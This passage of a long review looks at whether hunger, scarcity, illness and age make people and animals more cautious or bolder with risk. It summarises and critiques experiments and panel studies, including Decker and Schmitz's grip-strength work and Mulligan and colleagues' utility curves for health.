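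Part of this pattern would appear even if hunger had no effect, because people who score very high or very low on one occasion have often done so partly by chance and tend to score closer to the average on another. Levy and colleagues reply that chance alone would leave the spread of scores as wide as before, whereas in their data it was about a fifth narrower in the hungry session. This reply is sound in principle, but their significance test treated 1,000 resampled values from each session as separate observations, so the very small p-value mostly reflects the number of resamples. A narrowing of this size among 55 people is only suggestive.

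If the convergence is real, it matters more than the average effect, because a model that predicted slightly more risk-taking from every hungry person could match the group average and still be wrong about everyone who was bold to begin with.

Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, offered mice two levers with the same average payoff. One always delivered 0.01 ml of sugar water, and the other, at its riskiest setting, delivered 0.08 ml one time in eight. Mice with free access to food and water pressed both levers equally. After the researchers withheld food or water, mice working for sugar water clearly preferred the safe lever, while those working for sugar water with 20% alcohol remained indifferent. The reported tests imply a small sample of 11 mice across the two groups.

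The preference for the safe lever also faded within each hour-long session and was gone after about 40 minutes, presumably because the mice had drunk enough. They pressed the risky lever at a constant rate throughout. Hunger and thirst therefore made the mice press the safe lever more often without making them press the risky one less. Leblond and colleagues suggest that anything that makes an animal want a reward more will have the same effect.

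They conclude that their results falsify the budget rule, provided that a deprived animal counts as having a negative budget. But a thirsty mouse that can expect enough water from either lever has a positive budget, so the rule does not predict that it will gamble. The results do count against a looser idea that people often take from the rule, that hunger itself makes animals bold.

### Rich and poor surroundings

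People's willingness to gamble may also depend on how good their other opportunities are. Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, ran two online experiments in Japan, with 244 and 282 participants. On each trial, participants could take 10 points for certain or gamble for between 15 and 65 points. The chance of winning a gamble ranged from 20% to 60% in poor blocks of trials and from 40% to 80% in rich ones. The researchers didn't tell participants that the odds would change between blocks. They compared only the gambles that appeared in both kinds of block, which had a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success.

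In the first experiment, people who began in poor surroundings accepted 66% of these shared gambles, and people who began in rich surroundings accepted 51%. Both groups were risk-averse. Of the 33 shared gambles, 27 had an average above 10 points, so a risk-neutral person would have accepted at least 82%.

In the second experiment, everyone began in the same middling surroundings. One group then moved to poor surroundings and still accepted 58% of the shared gambles. The other moved to rich surroundings, and its acceptance rate fell from 60% to 53%. The groups therefore differed because people became choosier in rich surroundings, while those in poor surroundings didn't become noticeably bolder.

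People also accepted more gambles when their earlier surroundings had been poor. In the first experiment, the groups swapped surroundings halfway through. Those who moved from poor to rich surroundings accepted 57% of the shared gambles in the rich ones, compared with 51% for those who started there. In the second experiment, both groups finished in middling surroundings, where people accepted 58% of the shared gambles after a poor spell and 54% after a rich one. The difference between those two figures was not significant in the researchers' main test (p = 0.125), but the two groups' changes since the start differed significantly (p = 0.006).

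Mochizuki and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that people choose as foraging animals do, to maximise their long-term chance of survival. But their participants had no target to reach and no penalty for a low score, and everyone received the same 50 yen. Their regressions suggest a simpler explanation. The simulations reproduced the main patterns only when they included two measures of contrast: how a gamble's odds compared with those of the other gambles around it, and how the current surroundings compared with the previous ones. The number of points a person had already collected had a small effect in the expected direction, but the main patterns appeared without it.

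A 50% chance looks good to someone who has been seeing 20% and 30% chances. This contrast can lead people to take more risks after a run of bad offers, even if they have no need to meet and no fear of running out. Greater risk-taking after hard times therefore doesn't by itself show that a person's attitude to risk comes from need.

A small rat experiment gives similar evidence. In Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, four rats moved between two arenas where food pellets arrived more slowly the longer a rat stayed. In the standard arena pellets came one at a time, and in the risky arena they came in pairs but half as often. A rat that left one arena had to wait in a corridor before entering the other, for 5 seconds in some sessions and 30 seconds in others. The longer wait reduced the average harvest from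 70 pellets to 61.

The rats spent less time in the risky arena when the wait was short and equal time in both arenas when it was long, so they were averse to risk when food was plentiful and indifferent to it when food was scarcer. Garcia and Wikenheiser say this contradicts the budget rule, but by their own account the rule predicts tolerance of risk when food is scarce, which is roughly what they observed.

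The result doesn't bear on whether the hungry mice were typical, because the researchers kept every rat at 85–90% of its normal weight and fed it separately after the sessions. Hunger therefore stayed about the same while the richness of the surroundings varied. The comparisons also treat each visit as a separate observation, although all 578 came from four animals.

### Living near a threshold

A poor person may be close to a level of resources below which life becomes much worse, because they can no longer pay the rent or buy enough food. De Courson, Nettle and their colleagues call this level a desperation threshold. In their model, a person slightly above the threshold should avoid risk, since a small loss would do great damage, but a person below it should accept risks that offer a way back over it. The model is similar to the budget rule, except that people can live below the threshold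 for a long time, while a bird that misses its requirement dies that night.

Poverty can therefore produce both unusual caution and unusual boldness. A researcher who compared average risk-taking among poor and better-off people might find no difference, even if the poor group contained most of the very cautious people and most of the very bold ones. In the hunger experiment, by contrast, scarcity seemed to make people more alike. The two results don't conflict, because going without food for a morning brings few people near a desperation threshold.

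Some older evidence fits the model. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022), in *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses*, describe research from the early 1980s in which managers took more risks when results were below target, but became less risk-seeking or even risk-averse when a loss could bankrupt the firm. They also cite an experiment by Mishra and colleagues in which people with imaginary debts chose riskier investments when safer ones could not pay off what they owed.

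Their own experiment set a threshold directly. Each of the 43 students in the analysis played six blocks of 104 trials and began every block with 5,600 points. Each trial put roughly 20, 40, 60 or 80 points at stake. The student could accept a sure loss of part of the stake, or gamble between losing all of it and losing none. In 96 of the trials the two options had the same average loss, so the choices gave a clean measure of risk attitude. The other eight trials checked that students were paying attention. Two blocks had no minimum score. In two others the student had to finish with at least 2,800 points, and in the remaining two with at least 3,600, or earn nothing for the block. The researchers drew one block at random and paid a quarter of a euro cent for each point left in it.

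A student who took the sure loss on every ordinary trial would lose 25 points per trial on average, or 2,400 in total, and would finish with about 3,000 to 3,200 points once the attention checks are included. That is enough for the lower requirement, so a student who wanted to be certain of meeting it should not have gambled. It falls short of the higher requirement, which a student could reach only by gambling often, and even then the chance of success was probably below one in ten.

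| Points required at the end | Best way to meet the requirement | Trials on which students gambled | Blocks that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.1% | – |
| 2,800 | never gamble | 59.9% | 77 of 86 |
| 3,600 | gamble almost every time | 62.6% | 1 of 86 |

The increase at 3,600 points was in the predicted direction but small. At 2,800 points the students should have gambled less than with no requirement, but they gambled slightly more. They missed this requirement in nine blocks, and could probably have met it in all nine by accepting the sure losses.

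A requirement seems to have encouraged these students to take risks whether or not risks would help. They may not have realised that the safe option was enough, although they had already played two blocks and seen what totals they usually reached. The two blocks without a requirement always came first, so some of the increase could be due to boredom or practice. The experiment gives weak support to the prediction that people below a threshold become bolder, and none to the prediction that people just above it become careful.

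### A target and eight choices

People who have fallen behind should take more risks when they must reach a target by a deadline. To test this, Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, designed the eight-choice points game described earlier, in which a player who misses the target scores nothing, and scanned people's brains as they played. Judging from the reported tests, 18 people took part.

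The researchers measured how far behind a player was using risk pressure, defined as the points still needed divided by the number of choices left. It is zero once the player has reached the target. A player with 700 points and a target of 930 has a risk pressure of 57.5 with four choices left and 230 with one choice left.

The version that Cuevas Rivera and colleagues later used had targets of 595, 930, 1,035 and 1,105 points. Given its prizes and odds, a player who always took the safer option would collect about 816 points on average. That is well above the lowest target but well below the other three, so players had to take some risks in most rounds to reach the target.

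Players in the original experiment took more risks as risk pressure rose (t(17) = 6.88, p < 0.001), even after accounting for how good the risky offer was. The researchers also calculated how much the pressure should change each choice, given the prizes on offer and the choices still to come. That measure predicted behaviour even better (t(17) = 9.03). Players took the risky option more than half the time when it was near-optimal, but they followed the calculation more reliably when it favoured the safe option.

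Kolling and colleagues describe this as a baseline tendency towards risk aversion. Some of it may be sensible play. The safer option had the higher average in six of the eight pairs of offers, so someone who ignored the target and cared only about average points would have chosen it most of the time. The change with risk pressure is better evidence than the baseline, because the same people were choosing between the same kinds of offers under different conditions.

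Cuevas Rivera and colleagues had a new sample of 35 people play 48 rounds each, and risk pressure again predicted risky choices when they pooled everyone's data (p < 0.001). But when they tested each person separately, 25 of the 35 showed no significant change in risk-taking across levels of risk pressure.

This doesn't mean that 25 people ignored the target, because the test is fairly weak. It sorts choices by risk pressure alone, and the same pressure can describe very different situations. A player who needs 300 points from the last choice can still win if offered a 20% chance of 350. A player who needs 900 points from three choices also has a risk pressure of 300 but cannot win, because no offer appears twice in a round and the three largest prizes add up to 875.

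Cuevas Rivera and colleagues therefore fitted a model to all of each person's choices. The model included a curve for how much that person valued each possible final score. Individual curves fitted far better than a single curve for everyone, and the players fell into two groups. One group gave relatively little value to scores below the target. If the last choice was between a 60% chance of 180 points and a 35% chance of 260, a typical member of this group would shift towards the larger prize once they needed more than 180 points to reach the target. A typical member of the other group would hardly change their choice, and seemed to be collecting points without much regard for the target.

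Even the players who cared about the target placed some value on scores that fell short of it, though these earned nothing. A value curve that rose smoothly towards the target and beyond fitted their choices better than one that could represent the rules exactly. Valuing such scores would reduce any boldness near a deadline, as partial credit did for investors.

The payment may explain part of the difference between the groups. Everyone received €10 regardless of their score, so players lost no money by ignoring the target. The researchers suggest that the less responsive players may have been less motivated, although the two groups performed about equally well. An observer who assumed that everyone was trying to beat the target would have mistaken the second group's different goal for an unusual attitude to risk.

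Risk pressure rises both when a player has fewer points and when fewer choices remain, two factors that the hypothesis separates. For a player who still needs 300 points, it is 75 with four choices left and 150 with two. The experiments therefore contradict the time claim for people who are behind a target, but they provide little evidence about those who are ahead, for whom a shorter horizon may add no pressure. In the simulated AI race described earlier, the state of the game also mattered, but it depended on a rival rather than a fixed target.

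The students who played with a shrinking budget also faced a fixed end, and they showed no clear deadline effect. Wyszynski and Diederich compared each student's choices before and after the student had lost half of the points they could lose and still meet the requirement. Only 17% changed their rate of gambling significantly under the lower requirement, and 16% under the higher one; some gambled more and others less. In an earlier experiment in which people collected points towards the same requirements, the shares were 13% and 15%.

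This evidence is weaker than it looks. The students knew how long a block was, but the screen did not show which trial they had reached, so they had to count or guess how much time remained. A deadline could also change little, because throughout the block sure losses were enough to meet one requirement and the other was almost impossible to meet. A requirement slightly above what safe choices could achieve would have been a better test.

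### Seconds allowed for a single choice

Limiting the time for each choice is a separate matter because it doesn't shorten the person's future. Wyszynski and Diederich gave the students 3 seconds per choice in half of the blocks and 1 second in the rest. Overall, the time limit had no significant effect on how often they gambled (p = 0.72).

Time pressure did make the students more sensitive to wording. The screen described the sure option by what the student would keep in half of the trials, and by what the student would lose in the other half. For example, with 80 points at stake and a 40% chance of winning the gamble, the sure option was either to keep 32 points or, equivalently, to lose 48. People usually gamble more when they read about losses. With 3 seconds to choose, the students gambled on 64.0% of trials with the loss wording and 56.2% with the keep wording, a gap of about 8 percentage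 points. With 1 second, the gap was about 13 points (67.0% and 53.8%).

The overall effect of hurry differs across other studies. An earlier experiment by Diederich and colleagues, also with limits of 1 and 3 seconds, found less risk-taking under the shorter limit, as did some research comparing limits of about 8 and 32 seconds. Several others found no effect. The length of the limit may also change how much wording affects choices, because Svenson and Benson found that a 40-second deadline weakened the effect of wording.

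A hurried choice is therefore poor evidence of a person's risk attitude, because different wording can shift the choice more than any change in hunger or requirements did in the human experiments above.

### How the results bear on the two claims

In the table, hunger or a shortage of points stands in for poor health, and the number of choices left stands in for remaining time.

| Experiment | Health claim: a lower reserve brings caution | Time claim: less time left brings caution |
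|---|---|---|
| Symmonds and colleagues, 19 men | Weak support: slightly more cautious when fasting than just after a meal; no clear average difference an hour later | Not tested |
| Levy and colleagues, 55 people | Contradicts on average; supports for people who were bold after lunch | Not tested |
| Leblond and colleagues, mice | Supports for sugar water; no effect with alcohol | Not tested |
| Mochizuki and colleagues, 244 and 282 people | Contradicts, if poor surroundings count as a low reserve | Not tested |
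| Garcia and Wikenheiser, 4 rats | Weakly contradicts, on the same condition | Not tested |
| Wyszynski and Diederich, 43 students | Weakly contradicts: slightly more gambling under a higher requirement | No consistent change during a block |
| Kolling and colleagues, 18 people | Contradicts for players short of a target | Contradicts for players short of a target |
| Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 35 people | Contradicts in the pooled data; no significant change in 25 individuals | Contradicts in the pooled data; no significant change in 25 individuals |
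| Simulated AI race (2026) | Not tested: position against a rival varied | Not tested |

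## How illness and injury change willingness to take risks

None of those experiments involved people who were ill. The evidence on illness comes mainly from household panels, which question the same people every year or two, so researchers can compare a person's answers before and after their health declines. This evidence is hard to interpret because illness isn't random. People who fall ill tend to be older and more cautious to begin with.

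### A sudden loss of grip

Decker and Schmitz (2016), in *Health shocks and risk aversion*, found that Germans became less willing to take risks after a sharp decline in health. They measured health by grip strength, whereas most earlier studies had relied on people's own reports. Self-reports can mislead because someone who has become gloomier may report both worse health and less willingness to take risks.

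The data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys more than 20,000 people a year. Every second year from 2006, interviewers used a dynamometer to measure the grip strength, in kilograms, of about 5,000 of them. Each person squeezed it twice with each hand, and the best attempt counted. A weak grip often accompanies chronic disease, poor nutrition and early death, so grip strength serves as a rough measure of general health.

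The working-paper version, Decker and Schmitz's *Health Shocks and Risk Aversion* (2015), defines a health shock as a loss of at least 25% of grip strength within two years. The threshold comes from a Dutch study in which 89-year-olds whose grip declined that much over four years were more likely to die. There were 514 such shocks in 10,034 observations.

The people who suffered them already differed from everyone else two years earlier:

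| Two years earlier | People who later lost grip | Everyone else | Everyone else, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.6 | 51.7 | 58.1 |
| Women | 64% | 52% | 63% |
| Physical health score | 46.0 | 49.5 | 46.2 |
| Willingness to take risks, 0–10 | 4.04 | 4.48 | 4.09 |

Decker and Schmitz used matching to deal with these differences. They first estimated how likely each person was to have a shock, based on that person's earlier characteristics. Among people who had no shock, they then gave more weight to those whose estimated chance was close to that of someone who had one. The weighted group, in the last column, is very similar to the group that lost grip strength. A regression on the weighted data removes most of the remaining difference. The method can't correct for differences the survey didn't record.

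The survey asks people how willing they are in general to take risks, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very). A health shock lowered the answer by 0.25 points (standard error 0.095), or about 11% of a standard deviation. When the researchers compared only people who had given the same answer two years earlier, the drop was 0.19 points. Both drops are small, and people who were about to lose grip strength already scored 0.44 points lower than everyone else, a larger difference than the shock made.

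Larger losses of grip strength had larger effects. The estimate was 0.15 points with a threshold of 20% and 0.29 with a threshold of 30%. We would expect this if real illness is responsible, because a small loss may only mean that someone squeezed less hard the second time. Some people's recorded grip strength rose by more than half, so the measure is noisy. Effort could still bias the estimates, though, since a person in low spirits might squeeze less hard and also report less willingness to take risks.

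The change was mostly in low answers. After a shock, 51% of people answered 3 or less, compared with 43% in the matched group. The share who answered 7 or more hardly differed between the groups.

The working paper covered only the first two years and warned that the effect might wear off. The published version found that it lasted at least four years. It also concluded that changes in income did not seem to be the cause, though illness often reduces earnings and people with less money tend to be more cautious. Large medical bills are also an unlikely cause. German statutory insurance pays for almost all health care, as Lutter, Szentes and colleagues (2019) note in *Are health risk attitude and general risk attitude associated with healthcare utilization*.

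These findings support the health claim, but that claim holds remaining time fixed, and matching people by age doesn't. A large loss of grip strength predicts an earlier death, so a sixty-year-old who has lost a quarter of their strength has a lower life expectancy than one who hasn't. Some of the 0.25 points could therefore be a response to having less time left.

### Diagnoses, portfolios and partners

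Most other studies found a link in the same direction, with some exceptions. Schurer (2015) used the same German panel and, as Decker and Schmitz report, found that people with a diagnosed condition were less willing to take risks than healthy people, by about the same amount at all ages. Schurer cautioned against reading this as an effect of illness, since risk-takers may look after their health differently. When Decker and Schmitz applied their matching method to new diagnoses, such as cancer, diabetes or high blood pressure, willingness to take risks fell by only 0.09 points. This was much less than the drop after a loss of grip strength, perhaps because the diagnoses include conditions that many people hardly notice.

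They also describe a study by Gloede and colleagues (2013) in rural Thailand and Vietnam, which used a measure that combined illness with other household events. These events were associated with less willingness to take risks in Vietnam but not in Thailand, and Gloede and colleagues suggested that the two countries' health systems might explain the difference. Sahm (2012) found no clear effect of serious illness among older Americans. The doctoral thesis *Impact of health shocks on personality traits, economic preferences, and risky behaviors* also reports that economic preferences did not change after a health event.

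Savings decisions provide a different kind of evidence. Rice and Robone (2022), in *The effects of health shocks on risk preferences*, followed American couples, mostly over 50, and recorded when either partner first reported heart problems, cancer or a stroke. After a man's diagnosis, the share of the couple's financial wealth in stocks and bonds fell by 3 percentage points, from an average of about 41%. The chance that they held any stocks or bonds fell by 1.6 percentage points, a weakly significant result (p = 0.058). A woman's diagnosis had no detectable effect on either measure.

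The response depended on the man's personality. The share in stocks and bonds fell by 4.6 points when the man scored above the median for neuroticism, a tendency to worry and distress, and by a non-significant 0.9 points when he scored below it. It fell by 6 points among less extraverted men, while the drop among more extraverted men was close to zero.

Unlike survey answers, portfolios reflect decisions about real money, but they also change for reasons unrelated to risk attitude. Rice and Robone cite Berkowitz and Qiu (2006), who concluded that illness affects investments indirectly, by using up savings and forcing households to rearrange what is left. Rice and Robone's analysis takes account of wealth and income, but a couple might still sell shares to have cash ready for a carer.

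Mental illness seems to have a similar effect to physical illness. Li, Richter and Steinorth (2021), in *Mental health changes and the willingness to take risks*, used the German panel and a matching method like Decker and Schmitz's. People whose mental health dropped sharply became less willing to take risks, and those who then recovered regained about as much willingness as they had lost. Among people who neither recovered nor had another drop, the effect was still present after two years but not after four. The reversal is useful evidence because fixed differences between people who become ill and people who don't can't easily explain it.

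A person's willingness to take risks can fall when their partner becomes ill. Kokot (2017), in *Does a Spouse's Health Shock Influence the Partner's Risk Attitudes?*, studied 899 Germans whose partner had received a new diagnosis, usually heart disease, cancer or a stroke. Their willingness to take risks fell by 0.156 points, compared with 0.180 for people who became ill themselves. The effect appeared mainly in wives, with little sign of it in husbands.

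The partners' answers moved almost as much as the patients' did, even though the partners' own bodies had not changed. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29), so the true ratio between the two changes could be quite different. Still, worry, money and the work of caring for someone could account for a good part of what looks like an effect of a person's own bodily health.

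### What the survey question measures

The 0–10 question takes ten seconds to answer, yet Dohmen and colleagues (2011) found that people's answers predicted their choices in a lottery for real money. The answers also predicted smoking, share ownership and self-employment.

However, the question doesn't ask for a certainty equivalent, so nobody can convert a drop of 0.25 points into a coefficient of relative risk aversion. It also doesn't specify which risks to consider. A man with a damaged hip may answer 3 instead of 5 because he has stopped skiing, which is now more dangerous for him. He could be as willing as before to accept a given chance of a given injury. His answer would reflect a derived risk attitude, and he might still bet on a coin flip as he used to.

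People's stated willingness to take risks also depends on the area of life. Lutter and colleagues asked 1,823 people in and around Augsburg how willing they were to take risks in general and with their health. Answers averaged 4.46 for risks in general and 3.14 for health, and the correlation between the two was only 0.40. About 4% chose zero for risks in general, compared with 12.6% for health.

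The link between depression and risk-taking depends on how risk-taking is measured. According to Li and colleagues, Cobb-Clark and colleagues (2021) found that depressed people reported taking fewer risks in general and in driving, finance and sport, but more risks with their health. In a lottery for real money, they chose no differently from other people. One explanation is that their underlying attitude to risk hasn't changed but they expect things to turn out worse, which would make them wary of ordinary risks but would matter less in a lottery with stated odds.

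Behaviour after illness is similarly mixed. Bünnings, Simankova and Tauchmann (2025), in *Health shocks and health behavior*, found that after a sharp decline in physical health, people smoked less and ate more healthily but did less sport. After a decline in mental health, they were more likely to smoke. Few of these differences lasted more than two years. The reduction in smoking after physical illness could reflect greater caution, but it could equally reflect a doctor's warning that changed what patients believed about smoking.

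### Gambles over health itself

People in poor health seem more willing to take risks with their health. In *Risk Preferences Over Health*, Mulligan, Baid and colleagues (2024) estimated how people in the United States value different levels of health, on a scale from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (perfect health). They found that people were risk-seeking at low levels and risk-averse above 0.485. Risk aversion was strongest at perfect health, where the coefficient of relative risk aversion was 4.51.

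Mulligan, Baid and colleagues describe the experiment in their 2023 working paper. Participants imagined that they were 40 years old and that their health had dropped from its normal 100 out of 100. They chose between two treatments. One led to a guaranteed level of health for a year, and the other gave an even chance of a better or a worse level. Either way, their health would return to 100 after the year. By varying the guaranteed level, the researchers found each person's certainty equivalent for up to 13 such gambles.

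They then fitted a utility function to the answers:

U(h) = 1 − exp(−b·hᵃ), with a = 2.18 and b = 2.62,

where h is health from 0 to 1. The coefficient of relative risk aversion for this function is 1 − a + a·b·hᵃ. Near zero health only the first part matters, and it is −1.18. The coefficient then rises with health, to −1.14 at 0.1, 0.08 at 0.5 and 3.35 at 0.9. (The working paper prints the value at 0.5 as −0.08, but the formula gives a positive number.)

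Certainty equivalents make these numbers easier to judge. The fitted function implies the following for three of the gambles in the survey:

| Even chance of health at | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 40 | 30 | 31.2 |
| 20 or 100 | 60 | 54.4 |
| 80 or 100 | 90 | 88.2 |

The boldness at low health is mild. A typical respondent would turn down a certain 31 for an even chance of 20 or 40, but would accept a certain 32. Respondents take the gamble over 31 because the utility curve gets steeper at first. Going from 30 to 40 adds about 29% more utility than going from 20 to 30, perhaps because a small improvement still leaves a terrible condition terrible.

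The study has several limitations. The researchers left out 397 of the 1,144 participants because their answers to the later questions did not identify a certainty equivalent. Of these, 126 had always chosen the certain treatment and 54 had always chosen the risky one, so the exclusions removed more cautious people than bold ones. No gamble went below 20, so the coefficient at 0.1 is an extrapolation. With a and b both positive, the chosen formula can only produce a coefficient that rises with health. When the researchers instead fitted a function with a constant coefficient, they got 0.28, which is mild risk aversion at every level of health. In separate fits for each person, 527 of the 747 remaining participants went from risk-seeking to risk-averse as health rose, so the switch is not purely a product of the pooled formula. However, most of those individual fits used the same formula.

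The even chances may also matter. A later analysis, *Making Everyone's Preferences Count* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2026), allowed for the possibility that people weigh probabilities unevenly and mind losses more than they value gains, and it found signs of both. Some of what the first analysis attributed to the utility of health may therefore come from how people treat probabilities and losses.

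People seem less willing to gamble with their health when they could die immediately. In a 2008 study by van der Pol and Ruggeri, summarised in Healthcare Economist's *measuring risk preferences over health states* (2022), people tended to be risk-averse when a gamble included immediate death and risk-seeking in other gambles over health. The survey by Mulligan and colleagues had no gambles that included immediate death, so its result may not apply to a dangerous operation.

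### Why the two results are compatible

Decker and Schmitz found that people were more cautious after illness, while Mulligan and colleagues found that people were bolder at low levels of health. These findings would conflict only if people had one risk attitude for every kind of prize.

A woman with severe heart failure might refuse to lend her savings to her brother's new business, but turn down a treatment that is certain to help a little for one that will either let her walk to the shops again or do nothing. She won't risk the savings because they would be hard to replace now that she can't work. She gives up little by risking the small improvement, because it would still leave her stuck at home. She might well answer 2 on the 0–10 question.

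The studies also compare different things. Decker and Schmitz compared people who had become ill with similar people who had not. Mulligan and colleagues asked a general sample to imagine various levels of health, and used one utility function for all of them. The coefficient of 4.51 describes only choices between outcomes close to perfect health. The same healthy respondents were mildly risk-seeking when the possible outcomes were 20 and 40.

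Even the imagined starting point made little difference in the first analysis. Some participants started at 20 and saw the treatments as gains, while others started at 100 and saw them as losses, but the fitted curves were almost the same. Participants' choices depended on the gamble's possible outcomes. This is evidence about the value of health, and it contradicts the health claim only if sick people value health the way others imagine they would.

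Mulligan and colleagues cite research on the "value of hope" which suggests that some seriously ill patients prefer a risky therapy with a chance of a very good result to a risk-free one with the same average result. This research is mostly about length of life. Suppose one treatment gives two years for certain, and another, with the same average, gives a 10% chance of eleven years and a 90% chance of one. A patient who prefers the second is risk-seeking about years of life by the usual definition.

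The patient may have that preference because they treat a 10% chance as if it were larger, or because they don't believe the doctor's odds. Two years may also be too short for something important to them, such as seeing a child finish school. Then only the risky option could get them there, as in the last round of a game with a target score. We would call the preference an underlying liking for risk only if none of these explanations applied.

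It also isn't always obvious which medical choice is the risky one. Kokot mentions a 2002 study by Prosser and colleagues in which risk-seeking patients with multiple sclerosis were less likely to choose treatment, so for them the risky choice was to go untreated.

### When illness changes what money is worth

If illness does make people more cautious about money, one possible reason is that money benefits them less, or in different ways. Li and colleagues list the main evidence. Viscusi and Evans (1990) and Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) found that people in poor physical health have a lower marginal utility of consumption, meaning they gain less from spending an extra dollar. Evans and Viscusi (1991) did not confirm this. On balance, the evidence favours a reduction in marginal utility, but the question is far from settled.

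As in the earlier example of the $280 lottery ticket, a drop in the value of every dollar would not explain the extra caution unless the utility curve also changed shape.

Suppose an illness means that the first $90 of any prize must go on care, and the ticket's owner values only what remains, again as its square root. The prizes of $100 and $400 then leave $10 and $310. The ticket's certainty equivalent falls from $256 to about $230, the same as for a healthy person with a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.5. Illness could also make the ticket more attractive, if a large prize would pay for an operation that a small one wouldn't.

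State-dependent utility has a clearer effect on insurance. If someone's utility is the logarithm of their spending and they value every extra dollar 20% less when ill, they would buy only enough fairly priced insurance to spend 80% as much when ill as when healthy. An observer who assumed that money was equally useful in both conditions would mistake this partial coverage for a tolerance of risk.

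### Unavoidable risks in the background

Illness also brings risks that a person can't refuse, such as a relapse, a lost job or a bill of unknown size. Economists call these background risks. For many utility functions, background risk makes people less willing to take other risks, even unrelated ones.

The person in the earlier example, who has square-root utility and owns $100, would pay about 25 cents to avoid a coin flip for $10. If they instead own $180 but face an even chance of a $160 medical bill, their average wealth is still $100. Before they know whether the bill will come, they would pay about $1.05 to avoid the same flip, roughly four times as much. If the bill arrives, they will have only $20, and losing another $10 would hurt badly. That possibility outweighs the one in which they keep $180 and hardly notice the loss.

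The person's utility function is the same in both cases, so the extra caution is a derived risk attitude. The amount of extra caution depends on the function's shape. If the function is exponential, an unrelated background risk adds no caution.

Evidence for this mechanism in real households is indirect. Kokot cites Guiso and Paiella (2008), who found that people with more uncertain incomes were more risk-averse. Background risk could also explain why a husband's illness affects his wife, since both face the same uncertainty. Decker and Schmitz found that changes in income did not seem to drive the effect, but this does not rule out background risk, because a person's income can stay the same while their future income becomes much less certain.

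### Fear and low mood

Frightened people take fewer risks, at least in the laboratory. Decker and Schmitz describe an experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2015) in which participants became significantly less willing to take risks when threatened with electric shocks, a much smaller and briefer threat than a cancer diagnosis.

Several of the panel results fit this explanation. Rice and Robone found that more neurotic men responded more strongly. Partners can be as frightened as patients, and willingness to take risks returned when mental health recovered. Li and colleagues suggest that being unwell uses up mental effort. Someone with little left may reject anything that sounds risky instead of working out whether the likely gain is worth the risk.

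The lasting effect of losing grip strength is harder to explain by fear alone. It was still detectable after four years, while the effect of a mental health shock was not. The comparison is rough, because many people who lost strength never regained it and had continuing reasons to be afraid.

Fear and sadness may also affect beliefs. Most people overestimate their chances of good events, and Li and colleagues cite research in which depressed people did this less often. A patient who is no longer overoptimistic would turn down some gambles they used to accept, and might be choosing better than before.

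### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these mechanisms may operate in the same patient, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Effect on a healthy partner | Effect on lotteries with stated odds | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money has a different worth | Small, unless the couple share the costs of care | Yes, if the shape of the curve changes | Physical recovery |
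| Background risk | Yes | Yes, mainly for large stakes | Insurance or a clear prognosis |
| Fear or low mood | Yes | Yes if it changes the attitude itself, little if it only makes people pessimistic | A better mood, even without physical recovery |
| Ordinary activities are more dangerous | Small | No | Physical recovery |

Kokot's result for partners counts against any explanation limited to the patient's body. The paid lottery in the study of depression suggests that pessimism explains more than a change in attitude does, though only for that illness. There is almost no lottery evidence for physical illness. Sahm's measure, which according to Rice and Robone used hypothetical gambles over lifetime income, came closest and showed no clear effect.

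A better study would offer people lotteries for substantial sums before and after a diagnosis, and would record their mood, their insurance and what their doctors had told them. It would need several hundred newly ill people to detect a change of a tenth of a standard deviation. Only about one in twenty of the German participants lost a quarter of their grip strength in any two-year period, so the researchers would need to start with more than ten thousand people.

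## Age, life expectancy and willingness to take risks

People say they are less willing to take risks as they get older. Older people usually have fewer years left, but age also brings changes in health, income, family and memory, so the decline supports the time claim only if the shorter future causes it.

### How fast willingness falls

*Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) measured the decline in two household panels. The German panel, which Decker and Schmitz also used, provided 120,837 answers from 2004 to 2011 to the same 0–10 question about risks in general. The Dutch panel provided 35,173 sets of answers from 1993 to 2011 to six statements about financial risk, such as that it is worth borrowing money for a profitable investment.

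In both countries, willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations with each year of age. Over ten years, the drop is about 0.23 standard deviations, which is roughly half a point on the German scale and roughly half the difference between men and women. The decline was nearly linear until about age 65 and then flattened. The published version, *Risk attitudes across the life course* (2017), reports the same pattern.

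This is not the shape we would expect if people were responding to how little time they had left. Going from 30 to 40 still leaves most people with several decades, while going from 70 to 80 uses up much of what remains, yet the decline was slower at the older ages. (Frail people may leave a panel early, but people who stayed for at least eight years showed a similar decline.)

Dohmen and colleagues also checked the role of planning horizons more directly, using a separate 2005 German survey that asked people how often they considered the future one, five and ten years ahead. Accounting for the answers left the age pattern virtually unchanged. This is weak evidence about the very old, though, because planning horizons hardly varied before 60 and most people in the panels were younger.

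The same survey included a lottery for real money. Among 452 people, willingness to gamble fell by 0.009 standard deviations a year in men and 0.013 in women. Their answers to the survey question fell slightly faster, by 0.010 and 0.016. Participants were told the lottery's odds, so a gloomier view of the world in old age can't easily explain the decline.

### Separating age from birth year and period

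Someone who was 70 in 2010 might be cautious because of their age, because they were born in 1940, or because the financial crisis had just happened. Dohmen and colleagues cite Malmendier and Nagel (2011), who found that people who had lived through the Great Depression were less willing to take financial risks. More data can't separate these explanations, because any two of age, birth year and survey year determine the third. Following the same people over time holds their birth year fixed, but their age and the survey year still increase together.

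Suppose willingness depends on age and survey year:

willingness = a × age + b × survey year.

Since the survey year is the birth year plus age, the following equation fits the data equally well:

willingness = (a + b) × age + b × birth year.

In the German data, a is −0.012 and b is −0.010. Ageing therefore lowers willingness to take risks by 0.012 standard deviations a year if the downward trend across survey years reflects events that affected everyone, and by 0.022 if it reflects differences between generations. The corresponding Dutch figures are 0.009 and 0.024.

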